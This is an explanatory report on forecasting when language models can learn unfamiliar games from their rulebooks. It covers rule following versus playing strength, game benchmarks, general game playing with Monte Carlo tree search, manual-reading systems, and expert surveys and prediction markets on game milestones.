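# Forecasting when language models can learn new games and rule systems from text

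## What it means to learn a game from its rules

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers often test language models with games, and forecasters have asked when a system given a rulebook it has never seen will play about as well as an ordinary person.

Learning a game from its rules can involve at least four abilities. The first is answering questions about the rules. The second is *rule following*, which means making only legal moves and correctly tracking how each move changes the state of the game. The third is *playing strength*, which is how often a player wins, or how much it scores, against a stated opponent or human baseline. The fourth is *learning from practice*, which means improving over repeated plays of the same game without retraining the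 model. A language model can answer questions about the rules but fail to follow them, follow them but play badly, or play well but not improve with practice.

### A small example

One example is a variant of tic-tac-toe played on a board with three rows and four columns. X and O take turns marking an empty square, starting with X. The first player to have three of their own marks next to each other in a straight line (across, down or diagonally) loses. If the board fills up with no such line, the game is a draw.

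Here is a position late in a game, with O to move:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | X | | O |
| **2** | X | O | X | X |
| **3** | O | O | X | |

A move to c2 is illegal because X already holds that square. A move to c1 is legal, but it completes the diagonal a3, b2, c1, which loses immediately under these rules. A player who makes it has probably copied it from ordinary tic-tac-toe, where it would win. A move to d3 is legal but poor, although it looks sensible because it stops X from completing the diagonal b1, c2, d3. X answers at a1, and O has only the losing move c1 left. The right move is a1, because X must then complete either column c at c1 or the diagonal at d3, and both lose.

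A player can understand every rule and still play d3, because the rules give the consequences of a single move and the problem with d3 appears only two moves later. The rules also don't cover strategy in general. For example, O can always avoid losing this game by answering each X move on the square where a half-turn of the board would put X's mark. Any line O completed this way would be the image of a line X had already completed, so X would have lost first. (O has not been doing this in the position above.) A player could work out this strategy from the rulebook, which gives no hint that it is worth working out.

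### How a language model takes a turn

A language model that plays by text relies on other software, called the *harness*, to run the game. The harness sends the model the state of the game as text, extracts a move from the reply, applies it, and sends the new state. It may also store notes for the model or give it tools. A prompt template in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) contains the rules, the current board, the legal options, and an instruction to reason briefly and finish with exactly one of those options. For the position above, the harness would send the four rules, three rows of symbols, and perhaps the list "a1, c1, d3".

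If the prompt lists the legal moves, a model that copies an entry cannot play an illegal move such as c2, and the test no longer measures whether it could have found the legal moves itself. Harnesses also differ in how they handle illegal moves. In *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026), an illegal move ends the player's turn, and the referee never corrects it. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (Wang, Zhuang and Wu, 2025) declares the game lost after three illegal moves. *Reasoning, Memorization, and Fine-Tuning Language Models for Non-Cooperative Games* (2024) replaces the illegal move with a random legal one, which keeps the game going but hides the error. A model that wrote pure nonsense would then get the results of a random player.

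The text a model is working from has to fit in its *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. A description of a twelve-square board fits easily, but a thick rulebook plus the record of several hundred moves may not, and then the harness has to leave something out.

### Where the abilities come apart

Knowledge of rules can be tested without any play. *BoardgameQA* (2023) presents the state of a board game as a set of facts and its rules as a set of implications, then asks whether a statement follows, is false or remains open. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, though it still did not involve choosing moves. They described 121 games related to tic-tac-toe and had models predict, before any play, how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. For the 78 games where they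 could estimate the result of best play, GPT-5's predictions came close to it in 88% of cases, compared with 69% for people who had only read the same descriptions.

Wang and colleagues tested question answering and legal play separately, using screenshots of six familiar games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 66% of multiple-choice questions about chess positions correctly, but when asked for a move it gave a legal one only 13% of the time. Misreading the board explains some of this, since the model transcribed only 55% of the squares correctly. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o transcribed only 27% correctly and still gave legal moves 51% of the time. Both models are old and their rates have no bearing on current ones, but it is still relevant that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on the questions and worse on legal moves.

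A network can also learn to follow a game's rules without reading them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment on a network trained only on the move lists of millions of Othello games, with no description of the rules or the shape of the board. Although the network could hardly have explained Othello, its moves were legal 99.98% of the time, and they were still almost always legal when the researchers withheld a quarter of the possible games from training.

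The gap between legal play and good play is clearest in Lucca's experiment. In November 2026 he wrote hexfolk, a small strategy game in which two players on an island of hexagons capture villages, train units and try to take each other's capital. He gave the rules in text to two small language models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. When the models had to write out their own moves, 98% of their decisions were invalid. Lucca then had them choose from a numbered list of legal moves, which eliminated the invalid ones. The larger model then played 50 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, and won 5, drew 8 and lost 37. Both models lost every game against an opponent that followed a short hand-written priority list.

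Passivity seems to be part of the reason. The larger model took 0.9 actions per turn before ending it, while the random player took 2.8. Passivity doesn't explain everything, because another small model, Qwen, was as active as the random player and still failed to beat it. The list of options isn't a handicap in itself, since two models of a different type, which return a probability for each option instead of text, both beat the random player comfortably. Lucca could not afford to test a frontier model, so the result is little guide to how well the best systems play. It does show that a model can make only legal moves and still play worse than chance. *Clembench* (2023), an early collection of conversational games for language models, had already scored quality of play separately from compliance with the rules.

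A model may play a game well without having learned it from the rules or from practice during the test. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports a model of 4 billion parameters that reaches an Elo chess rating of 2697, the level of a typical grandmaster and well above every frontier model. The model reached that rating through training on chess, so the rating does not predict how well it would play the small 3-by-4 game.

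A language model's internal weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn from one play to the next only through text that the harness carries over. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this text matters by having each model play 20 text games five or ten times each. When the harness discarded the record after every play, Claude Opus 5's scores fell by about 5 points between the early plays and the late ones. In a coding harness that let the same model look back over earlier feedback and run calculations, its scores rose by 21 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0), but Qwen 3.8 Max, which averaged 51.1, improved the most.

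Seeing the history of earlier play does not guarantee that a model will improve, either. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of people reliably got better over repeated rounds of a coordination game, while groups of language models mostly performed at the same level over ten games and sometimes got worse. A test with one play per game cannot detect how performance changes with repeated play, and *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) observes that most game tests of language models have measured only competence within a single play.

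### Supplied or discovered, new or altered

In hexfolk, the prompt includes the rules. Learn2Play Bench gives the player a goal and a list of actions but not the rules, so the player has to try the actions to find out what they do. In one of its games, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Success with supplied rules depends on reading and applying them, while success with hidden rules depends first on running informative experiments. A result in one setting therefore cannot settle a forecast about the other.

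*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both settings on the same on-screen puzzles, which normally come without instructions. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to discover the rules itself, it could state 43% of them correctly and completed 50% of the levels. With a card that spelled out the rules, it stated 88% correctly but completed only 60% of the levels. In one puzzle, the player unscrews boards and must park each screw in an empty hole. Filling the last hole without freeing a board makes the puzzle impossible to finish. When one hole was left, three quarters of the model's moves filled it. This repeats the d3 mistake, in which a move accomplishes something visible but uses up an option the player is about to need.

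A *novel game* is one the system did not encounter in training, because the game is new or obscure or because somebody has changed its rules. The definition reflects a worry about *contamination*, the presence of a test's content, or something closely related, in a model's training data. Hexfolk is free of direct contamination because it did not exist when the models were trained, although Lucca concedes that its mechanics borrow from a well-known genre. Novelty comes in degrees. Collins and colleagues measure it by counting the features in which a game differs from ordinary tic-tac-toe. The 3-by-4 game differs in two (the board and the losing line), and their collection includes a similar game in which three in a row loses on a 4-by-4 board.

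Familiarity with the original game helps a model with a variant's notation and turn order but misleads it where the rules have changed, which is why reversed and altered games can serve as a formal test. Disguising a game does not reliably remove this familiarity. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that when a game's surface was rewritten but its structure was left alone, the models' written reasoning often named the original. Familiarity also matters within games whose rules every model has read many times. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-5, at a moderate reasoning setting, proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar chess positions. It argues that someone who has learned the rules should get slower in an unfamiliar position, and perhaps play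 worse, but should not start breaking them.

That paper also acknowledges that it had no human players on its own positions, so it cannot rule out that people's choice of moves would suffer there too. It lacks a *human baseline*, the measured result of human players under stated conditions, for comparison. Baselines vary a lot in quality. Zhang and colleagues had one person, who solved everything. Li and colleagues ranked their human players by best score and reported results for the top one, three and five, and whether the model beats them depends on which group is used. On best scores, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 80.1, behind the top player (84.3) but ahead of the averages for the top three (79.1) and the top five (75.1). On scores averaged over all plays, it was ahead of even the top player, 61.0 to 53.5. None of these people is the ordinary person that the forecaster's question is about.

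### How small errors add up

If a model makes a legal move with probability *p*, independently of its earlier moves, the chance that it makes *n* moves with no illegal ones is $p^n$. At 99% per move, a model that makes 60 moves in a game has a probability of $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%, of making no illegal moves. At 99.9% per move, the probability is about 94%. To reach 95%, the model can make no more than roughly one illegal move in 1,200 on average.

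One clean game is therefore weak evidence of dependable skill. The 99.9% player produces one only 1.7 times as often as the 99% player. Ten clean games in a row are much stronger evidence, because they are about 230 times as likely from the better player. A single win is also weak evidence of playing strength. After one win in one game, the formula Lucca uses for his 95% intervals gives a range of 21% to 100% for the true win rate.

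Partial credit can conceal the same problem. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games, a position and a move, and asked for the complete position that results. They measured the overlap between the facts in the answer and those in the true position, and separately counted how often the answer was entirely right. On chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overlap of 0.998, but 85% of its answers were entirely right. Llama 3.3 70B had an overlap of 0.940 on a game called platformJumpers and got no position entirely right. If a player has to track the position from memory, one wrong fact is enough to make later positions wrong, and the models did do worse when the task ran over several moves.

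We can use LongPuzzleBench to check the arithmetic on whole tasks. Kimi K3 solved 92.6% of the levels it reached in series of ten. If its failures were independent, it would be expected to complete 46% of the series. It completed four out of eight.

Independence is still only a convenient assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol, retrying one of the screw puzzles from the start, followed the same path into the same dead end in 10 of 12 attempts. Errors that come from a misunderstanding repeat like this, and they stay hidden until the relevant situation arises. A model that has the castling rule wrong will show no sign of the error in any chess game where it does not try to castle. So the games have to be varied enough to bring the rare rules into play, as well as numerous.

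### What a forecast has to contain

A forecast about a capability needs an event, a date, a probability and *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for judging whether the forecast came true. "Soon AI will learn any board game from the rulebook" has none of these in usable form. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has asked forecasters a more definite question about board games.

Most of the difficulty lies in setting the criteria. They have to specify who picks the games, how new the games must be, whether the harness may list the legal moves, how illegal moves are penalized, how many games count, and which people provide the baseline. They also have to specify whether the model may use tools and, if so, whether solving a game by running a program counts as learning it. The 3-by-4 board has at most 531,441 arrangements of marks, so a model that may write and run a short program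 can search them all and never choose a losing move when a better one exists.

Forecasters also have to choose how strictly to treat illegal moves. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, in which the system learns the rules only as play begins and fails if it breaks any of them. By the arithmetic above, a player whose moves are 99.9% legal would fail about one in 17 games of 60 moves. Ordinary people, who sometimes move a piece wrongly and take it back, might not pass either, so a forecast with this condition sets a standard above ordinary human performance.

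Lucca's protocol is a good example of setting criteria in advance. He wrote down his questions and expected answers before the games that would test them, reserved starting positions for the test, and counted one player as better than another only if their 95% intervals did not overlap. Under that rule, 20 wins to 27 with three draws in 50 games does not show that either player is better. He had also predicted in writing that a model restricted to legal moves would beat the random player. It lost, and his results table lists the prediction as refuted.

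## 2005 to 2019: programs that read rules, and the first expert forecasts

Programs that can start playing an unfamiliar game given only its rules are older than language models. The International General Game Playing Competition, which began in 2005, gives each program the rules of an unfamiliar game, such as a chess variant. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that programs get 5 or 10 minutes to study the rules and then one minute per move. Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, explained the competition's purpose by asking whether the intelligence in ordinary game programs lies in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it. Programmers in the competition can't supply a recipe for the game because they don't know what it will be.

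### Rules as logic

The programs do not read English. They receive the rules in Game Description Language (GDL), a formal language in which each rule is a statement of logic. Here are three rules for the 3-by-4 game from the previous section, where three in a row loses:

```
(<= (legal ?p (mark ?col ?row))
    (true (cell ?col ?row blank))
    (true (control ?p)))

(<= (next (cell ?col ?row ?p))
    (does ?p (mark ?col ?row)))

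(<= (goal x 100)
    (line o))
```

The symbol `<=` means "if", and anything that starts with a question mark is a variable. The first rule allows a player to mark a square if the square is blank and it is that player's turn. The second puts the player's mark in the chosen square in the next position. The third gives X the full score of 100 if O has a line (other rules define what a line is). In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the third rule would have `(line x)` in its last row.

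To find the legal moves, a program looks for every way of filling in the variables that makes the conditions true. In the position from the previous section, the list of current facts includes `(control o)`, `(cell a 1 blank)`, `(cell c 1 blank)` and `(cell d 3 blank)`. The first fact sets the player to O. The other three each supply a column and a row, so the program derives exactly three moves: a1, c1 and d3. It doesn't derive a move to c2 because the list doesn't include c2 as blank. A complete description must also state things that no human rulebook would mention, such as that marks stay on the board from one turn to the next. Even so, a complete description of chess fits into about four pages.

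If the description is correct, a program that derives its moves this way cannot break a rule or lose track of the board. Those were the most common failures of the small language models in Lucca's hexfolk experiment.

In the competition, a person reads the English rules, resolves any ambiguities and translates them into GDL before the program receives them. IEEE Spectrum's article omits this step when it describes the software as facing opponents after reading only "the game's rulebook". General game playing tested everything after this translation. Researchers did not use language models for the translation until the 2020s, when they had them turn rulebooks into code.

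### Choosing a move by random play

A program that knows the legal moves still has to work out which ones are good. The first generation of general game players used the rule of thumb of choosing moves that left them many options and their opponent few, with limited success. From 2007 a second generation used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which needs only the ability to list and apply legal moves, and a GDL description provides this.

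The search builds a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For every move it records *n*, the number of simulated games that have passed through it, and *w*, the number of those that the player making the move went on to win. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows moves already in the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of a formula given below.
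2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. From there it plays the game to the end, choosing random legal moves for both sides.
4. It adds 1 to *n* for every move along its path through the tree, and 1 to *w* for those whose player won.

The formula is

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *N* is the number of simulated games that have passed through the position in which the choice arises. The first term is the move's win rate so far. The second is large for moves the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the tries add up. The constant *c* sets how much weight curiosity gets against results.

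Suppose that the program has run nine rounds for O in the position above. It has tried a1 five times and won all five, d3 twice with one win, and c1 twice with no wins. With *c* = 1.4, the choice between the two better moves works out as follows:

- a1: 5/5 + 1.4 × √(ln 9 / 5) ≈ 1.00 + 0.93 = 1.93
- d3: 1/2 + 1.4 × √(ln 9 / 2) ≈ 0.50 + 1.47 = 1.97

So the tenth round goes to d3, although a1 has never lost. (With *c* = 1 it would have gone to a1, by 1.66 to 1.55.)

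That round is useful because d3 is the trap described in the previous section. It wins half of its random games only because a random opponent picks the losing reply, c1, half of the time. As the search returns to d3, it adds X's replies to the tree and records the results of each. The formula, now applied to X's choices, starts to favor the good reply, a1. From then on, most of the simulated games through d3 end in a loss for O, and d3's win rate sinks toward zero. When the minute is up, the program plays the move it has tried most, a1, without having been given any information about traps.

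Random play is also uninformative when winning takes a long and exact sequence of moves, because nearly all random games then end the same way and the win rates hardly differ. According to IEEE Spectrum, the third generation of programs, dominant by 2015, made better use of the start clock by analyzing the game description before play began, so that they could play more efficiently.

Programs struggled against people at the first "Carbon versus Silicon" match in 2005, but people did not beat them again in the next ten years. These matches are a weak human baseline because they were exhibitions and IEEE Spectrum reports neither the scores nor the strength of the human players. Still, they suggest that by the mid-2010s a program could outplay people at a game new to both, once someone had formalized the rules. The same programs probably could not keep up with software built specifically for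 Go or poker.

### Manuals in plain English

A separate line of research started from ordinary text. In 2009 Eisenstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules of a game by extracting logical formulas from documents and combining them with records of play. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014), first presented in 2011, instead used text as a source of advice. The text was the official manual for Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities and build empires.

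One passage in the manual recommends building a city on plains or grassland with a river running through it. A program that reads the manual can learn to link the word "river" to map squares that contain a river, and then use the rest of the sentence's advice. Without the manual, it would have to found cities in many places and see how those games turned out before it learned that rivers help.

The system learned such links as it played. At each turn it ran simulated games from the current position, as general game players do. It used a neural network to estimate the value of an action from features of the position, the action and the text. Experience in one position could therefore carry over to similar ones, unlike in basic tree search, which keeps a separate record for each move in each position. The network also had to choose the sentence in the manual most relevant to the current position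 and identify which of its words described an action and which described a situation. It had no labeled examples to learn this from, only the results of the simulated games. Sentence choices that led to better results became more likely.

The baseline was a similar Monte Carlo player without access to the text. Over full-length games, the player with the manual won more than 65% against the game's built-in AI, 34 percentage points more than the baseline, which must have won roughly three in ten. Since the two players were otherwise alike, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the text raised playing strength. There was no human baseline, though, and beating a commercial game's built-in AI doesn't show that a program can play like a person.

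The system did not learn the rules from the manual, either. The game software determined which actions were legal and what they did, and the simulations ran on that software. Branavan and colleagues say explicitly that the text offered high-level advice. Their system used strategy tips from the manual, while the general game players used a hand-translated version of the rules, so neither could have started playing an unknown board game from its printed rulebook alone.

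A decade later, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, added the objection that many of the features in the Civilization system were handmade for that game. They also criticized the work done in between. Several systems had learned to use written descriptions in small grid worlds, but the descriptions came from templates. One system needed 200 million training samples built from the same templates used in the test, and then performed worse when the grid grew from 6-by-6 to 10-by-10 with the mechanics unchanged.

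Wu and colleagues used the manuals that Atari had printed for its video games. These games are a standard test for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Learning this way can be slow. In Skiing, where the player only steers left and right down a slope, the strongest program needed 80 billion frames of play, while a person can master the game in minutes.

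Their remedy, called Read and Reward, has two steps. A manual of two or three pages was too long for the language models they used, so one model first extracts short answers to fixed questions, such as what the objective is and what happens when the player hits a given object. A second model then uses those answers to reply yes or no to a question of the form "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" Whenever the player's character touches a ghost, the learner receives a bonus of 5 points if the reply was yes and a penalty of 5 if it was no. The learner still learns everything else by trial and error.

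The paper reports speed-ups of 1.67 times in Tennis, 2 times in Ms. Pac-Man and 112 times in Breakout. Wu and colleagues trained a learner called Agent57 without the manual for a million steps, then counted how many steps a version with the manual needed to match its performance. In Breakout that took 8,911 steps.

The figure of 112 is less impressive than it looks. According to the caption, these results come from a modified setting where the score arrives only at the end of the game, although the running text introduces them as results for normal scoring. In the modified setting, Agent57 scored 2 points at Breakout without the manual. If the caption is right, the manual let the learner reach that very poor score 112 times sooner. The ratio does not compare the learner with a person or a fully trained system. With normal scoring, the manual did not improve the final score.

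The system worked from the screen alone only in Skiing. In the other three games, it read the positions of objects from the simulator's memory. Its Skiing score was 60% better than random play but far below Agent57's best. It used far fewer frames, a reduction the paper gives as more than 10 times in one place and 1,000 times in another. As late as early 2023, a system that used a real game manual got little more from it than a list of things to touch or avoid, and then practiced for hundreds of thousands of steps.

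### What experts expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, a few weeks after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a group led by Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 people responded, 21% of those contacted. The survey included general questions about human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, eight of which concerned games. Each respondent saw only some of the milestones.

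For a given milestone, some respondents gave the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the point where the average reached 50% as the median. The last column below shows that median added to 2016.

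| Milestone, in the survey's words where quoted | Respondents | Median (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 39 | 3 | 2019 |
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 37 | 3.6 | 2020 |
| Beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time | 24 | 6 | 2022 |
| "Outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games", given "only 20 minutes of training play time" and "no game specific knowledge" | 33 | 6.6 | 2023 |
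| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 38 | 8.8 | 2025 |
| For any game a machine plays well, explain its moves in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman" | 38 | 10.2 | 2026 |
| "Play a randomly selected computer game", difficult ones included, "about as well as a human novice", with "less than 10 minutes of game time" beforehand | 44 | 12.4 | 2028 |
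| "Defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games" as those players have played | 42 | 17.6 | 2034 |

The random computer game milestone comes closest to this report's subject. It requires a machine to reach an ordinary human standard at an unfamiliar game after very little preparation, but that preparation consists of playing. None of the eight items gives the machine a rulebook, so the survey has no forecasts about learning a game from its written rules, even though general game playing had begun eleven years earlier and the Civilization work five years earlier. The only milestone that mentions instructions is about assembling LEGO sets.

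The dates are also less precise than one decimal place suggests. Each is based on answers from between 24 and 44 people. The two ways of asking the question should have given the same answer but did not, and Grace and colleagues averaged the results because nobody knew which was more accurate.

### How the dates moved

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in 2023, set the two editions side by side and graded the milestones. He seems to have used the respondents' direct answers about the 50% year, so his 2016 dates differ from those above, by almost ten years in the case of Go. His figures are comparable with one another, though:

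| Milestone | 2016 answer | 2022 answer | Reached by 2023, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | no |
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | yes, in 2019 |
| StarCraft 2 | 2020 | 2025 | no |
| Half of Atari after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | no |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | no |
| Explaining moves | 2026 | 2031 | yes, in 2022 |
| Random computer game | 2026 | 2032 | no |
| Go with human-scale practice | 2024.5 | 2032 | no |

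All eight dates moved later between 2016 and 2022, by a median of five and a half years, compared with three years across all 32 milestones. Since six years had passed, the 2022 experts expected to wait about as long for each game as the 2016 experts had. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and gave whatever number of years sounded right for a problem of medium difficulty. The poker answers support him. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, and all three judges agreed that this met the milestone, but the 2022 respondents still forecast it for 2027.

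Alexander's decision to count the explanation item as achieved in 2022 is generous, since the item covers every game that machines play well. His refusal to count the Atari item looks too strict, because he paraphrases it as beating the best human players, while the survey asked for better scores than professional game testers. In 2020 Agent57, the learner that Wu and colleagues later used, exceeded the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. "All Atari games" covers more than those 57, but if the result counts, the milestone came about five years before the median forecast from 2016.

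The third edition, in autumn 2023, had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts for 21 of the 32 original milestones had moved earlier since 2022 and 11 had moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. None of the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years is a game, so they expected every game task to be achieved by 2033. However, one of the six resembles a game with hidden rules, since it involves spending time in a virtual world and then writing down the equations that govern it. The median forecast for that task was 12 years, compared with 14.8 in 2016.

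A fourth round of the survey took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2047 in the 2023 round and 2061 in the 2016 round.

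### The Angry Birds miss

The 2016 respondents expected Angry Birds to be the first of the 32 milestones reached. In the game, the player fires birds from a catapult to knock down towers of blocks in as few shots as possible. By Alexander's reading, the respondents were 90% sure that a program would beat the best humans by 2023. None had, and this was the only 2016 milestone whose outcome fell outside the forecast's 90% range. The 2022 respondents again expected it to be reached first.

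The task as worded was harder than the game's reputation suggests. "New levels" meant that a program could not practice on the test levels beforehand, and its play would be compared with that of "the best human players", not novices. An existing contest for Angry Birds programs served as the reference point. This made the item unusually concrete, and perhaps that concreteness made success seem close.

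AlphaGo's recent victory was poor evidence about this task. Go has a short list of exact rules that a computer can apply perfectly and as often as needed, which is what tree search requires. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks, and by the survey's estimate it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as Lee Sedol had played in his life. An Angry Birds program that receives only the screen image has no exact rules to search with. It must estimate where the blocks are and how they will topple, and a small change in the angle of a shot can decide whether a tower falls. It also can't take back a bad shot to try others.

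The respondents knew how much AlphaGo owed to practice. A machine had already won at Go, but they gave a median of 17.6 years for one to beat the best players with only as much practice as a human gets. A different subset of respondents gave a median of three years for Angry Birds, where the machine would have to play new levels without practicing them. If this second group had reasoned about practice as the first did, its forecast would have been much later.

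Still, the miss may be due as much to a lack of effort as to the difficulty of the task. Grace and colleagues explain in the 2023 edition that a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, do it in under a year. No such lab is known to have spent anything like as much on Angry Birds as DeepMind spent on Go. The respondents had no reason to expect a serious attempt, and without one, the lack of a winning program cannot show that the forecast was wrong by this definition.

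## 2020 to 2024: forecasts with dates and conditions

The expert surveys described each milestone in a sentence or two and named no one to judge whether a machine had reached it. Later forecasters wrote longer questions that specified how the result would be decided, and posted them on public sites. On Metaculus, users submit forecasts and the site combines them. Manifold is a *prediction market*, a site where people trade on an outcome and read the price as a probability. Traders who think an event is more likely than the price implies buy "yes" shares, which pushes the price up. They trade with play money called mana. The Manifold prices below come from stored copies of its pages, so each date is when the copy was made, and the price may be slightly older.

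### Carlini's board-game question

Unlike the survey milestones, a question that Nicholas Carlini published in November 2024 gives the machine a rulebook. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that people hold confident opinions about AI in a form nobody can refute, such as "AIs can never reason." A claim that no AI will ever beat a human at Go, by contrast, can turn out false. He wrote roughly 30 questions with definite answers, asked readers for their predictions, and offered to email them a reminder of those predictions every January from 2026 to 2030.

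Carlini asked for the chance that an off-the-shelf AI system, given the rules of "an arbitrary turn-based board game", can play roughly as well as a casual player. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual* reproduces the question with its full conditions and his reason for asking it. He argues that current systems are very good at what they have trained on and very bad at everything else, and that a model able to take on an entirely new kind of problem with only a description of what to do would be an important change to the world. He concedes that board games only partly measure this ability.

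The conditions greatly narrow the word "arbitrary". Only typical family games that an ordinary shop might stock count, and the example is Monopoly. This makes the question easier to judge but weakens its connection to Carlini's reason for asking it. Monopoly's rules and plenty of advice on playing it are widely available online, so the game is not new to any language model, and a system could pass by relying on its training data. A family game published after the model's training would avoid this problem, but the conditions do not require one.

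The AI system has to match, without practice, a casual player who has already played the game for several hours. That player often plays similar games but hasn't competed in this one or studied its strategy. The system receives only the rules and the information that it will be playing with other people. No human may fine-tune it, that is, train it further on examples of the game. Training on other board games is allowed, and because the ban covers fine-tuning "by a human", it might permit a system that tunes itself.

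The system must also follow the game from video shot from a player's viewpoint and audio of the conversation. It gets both before each turn and must answer with an action, which a human can carry out. Monopoly players agree their trades aloud, so the system needs the audio to follow them. In any game, misreading the board in the video can turn a sensible plan into an illegal move, as some of the screenshot tests by Wang and colleagues showed. A system that plays well from a clean text description could therefore still fail when it has to work from video and audio.

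Obviously illegal or completely nonsensical moves disqualify the system. Carlini doesn't specify how many games it must play or how many errors it may make, so a strict judge could fail it for one such move in hours of play. The word "obviously" leaves some room for mistakes that people also make.

On the questionnaire page, Carlini defines an "AI system" as anything that works without human input, including a language model that uses the internet or writes and runs programs. The system is therefore allowed to turn the rulebook into a program and search for good moves, much as the general game players did, or to look up strategy advice, which the casual player by definition has not studied. The copy on Manifold omits this definition, so a trader who reads only that page could easily assume that the model has to play unaided.

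On 30 October 2025 the market's prices were 51% for "by 2027" and 77% for "by 2030". These prices imply a chance of (77 − 51) / (100 − 51), or about 53%, that the event will happen by the later date if it hasn't happened by the earlier one. They deserve little weight because only seven people had traded, for a total of 206 mana, and the only comment was an advertisement. Both prices matched those on 17 August, when Manifold listed six traders. The market also doesn't define "by 2027". Carlini's January reminders are consistent with a deadline at the start of the year, which would make the first date 1 January 2027.

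### Ranges that were too narrow

About half of Carlini's questions asked for a range instead of a probability. Respondents had to give a low and a high figure that they were 90% sure the answer would fall between. In February 2025, long before any answers were due, Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that most of these ranges must be too narrow.

His example is a question about what share of the other participants in programming contests the best off-the-shelf AI system will beat. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain of being right. Most people gave a narrow range, and the ranges were so scattered that at most half could contain any given result.

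For example, suppose that half of the respondents give a range of 40% to 60% and the other half give 70% to 90%. A result of 50% would fall only in the first range, 80% only in the second, and 65% in neither. At most half of the respondents can be right, although all of them claimed to be 90% sure.

Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, so bad luck is a poor explanation. People who judge their own uncertainty well can still do badly on one question, but over many questions their 90% ranges should contain the answer about nine times in ten. Carlini found the overconfidence both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in those who thought language models would never be useful.

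The finding doesn't carry over directly to the board-game question, which asked for a probability. An answer of 51% doesn't rule out either outcome, so no one can show before the event that it is overconfident. But the respondents were readers of a technical website who had just read a warning about confident opinions, and they still claimed to know more than they could.

### An unseen type of video game

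In the other well-known forecasts about unfamiliar games, the player can learn how the game works by playing it. One began as a thought experiment in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue whose participants included Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. They disagreed about when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

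Erdil doubted that AI systems would soon learn unfamiliar things as people do. Cotra described a hypothetical system that developers had trained to pick up one new video game after another, including platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. She asked whether his timelines would change if, in 2025, he saw this system become decent at a first-person shooter, a genre new to it, after about an hour of trying things out. Erdil answered that he would probably move substantially toward her view.

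Cotra leaned slightly toward thinking such a system would not arrive soon. She expected the first AI systems able to replace engineers to have coding instincts from direct training, like a grizzly bear's instincts for catching salmon, and to remain worse than people at learning something unrelated. If she saw transfer this strong, she would expect everything else to go faster too.

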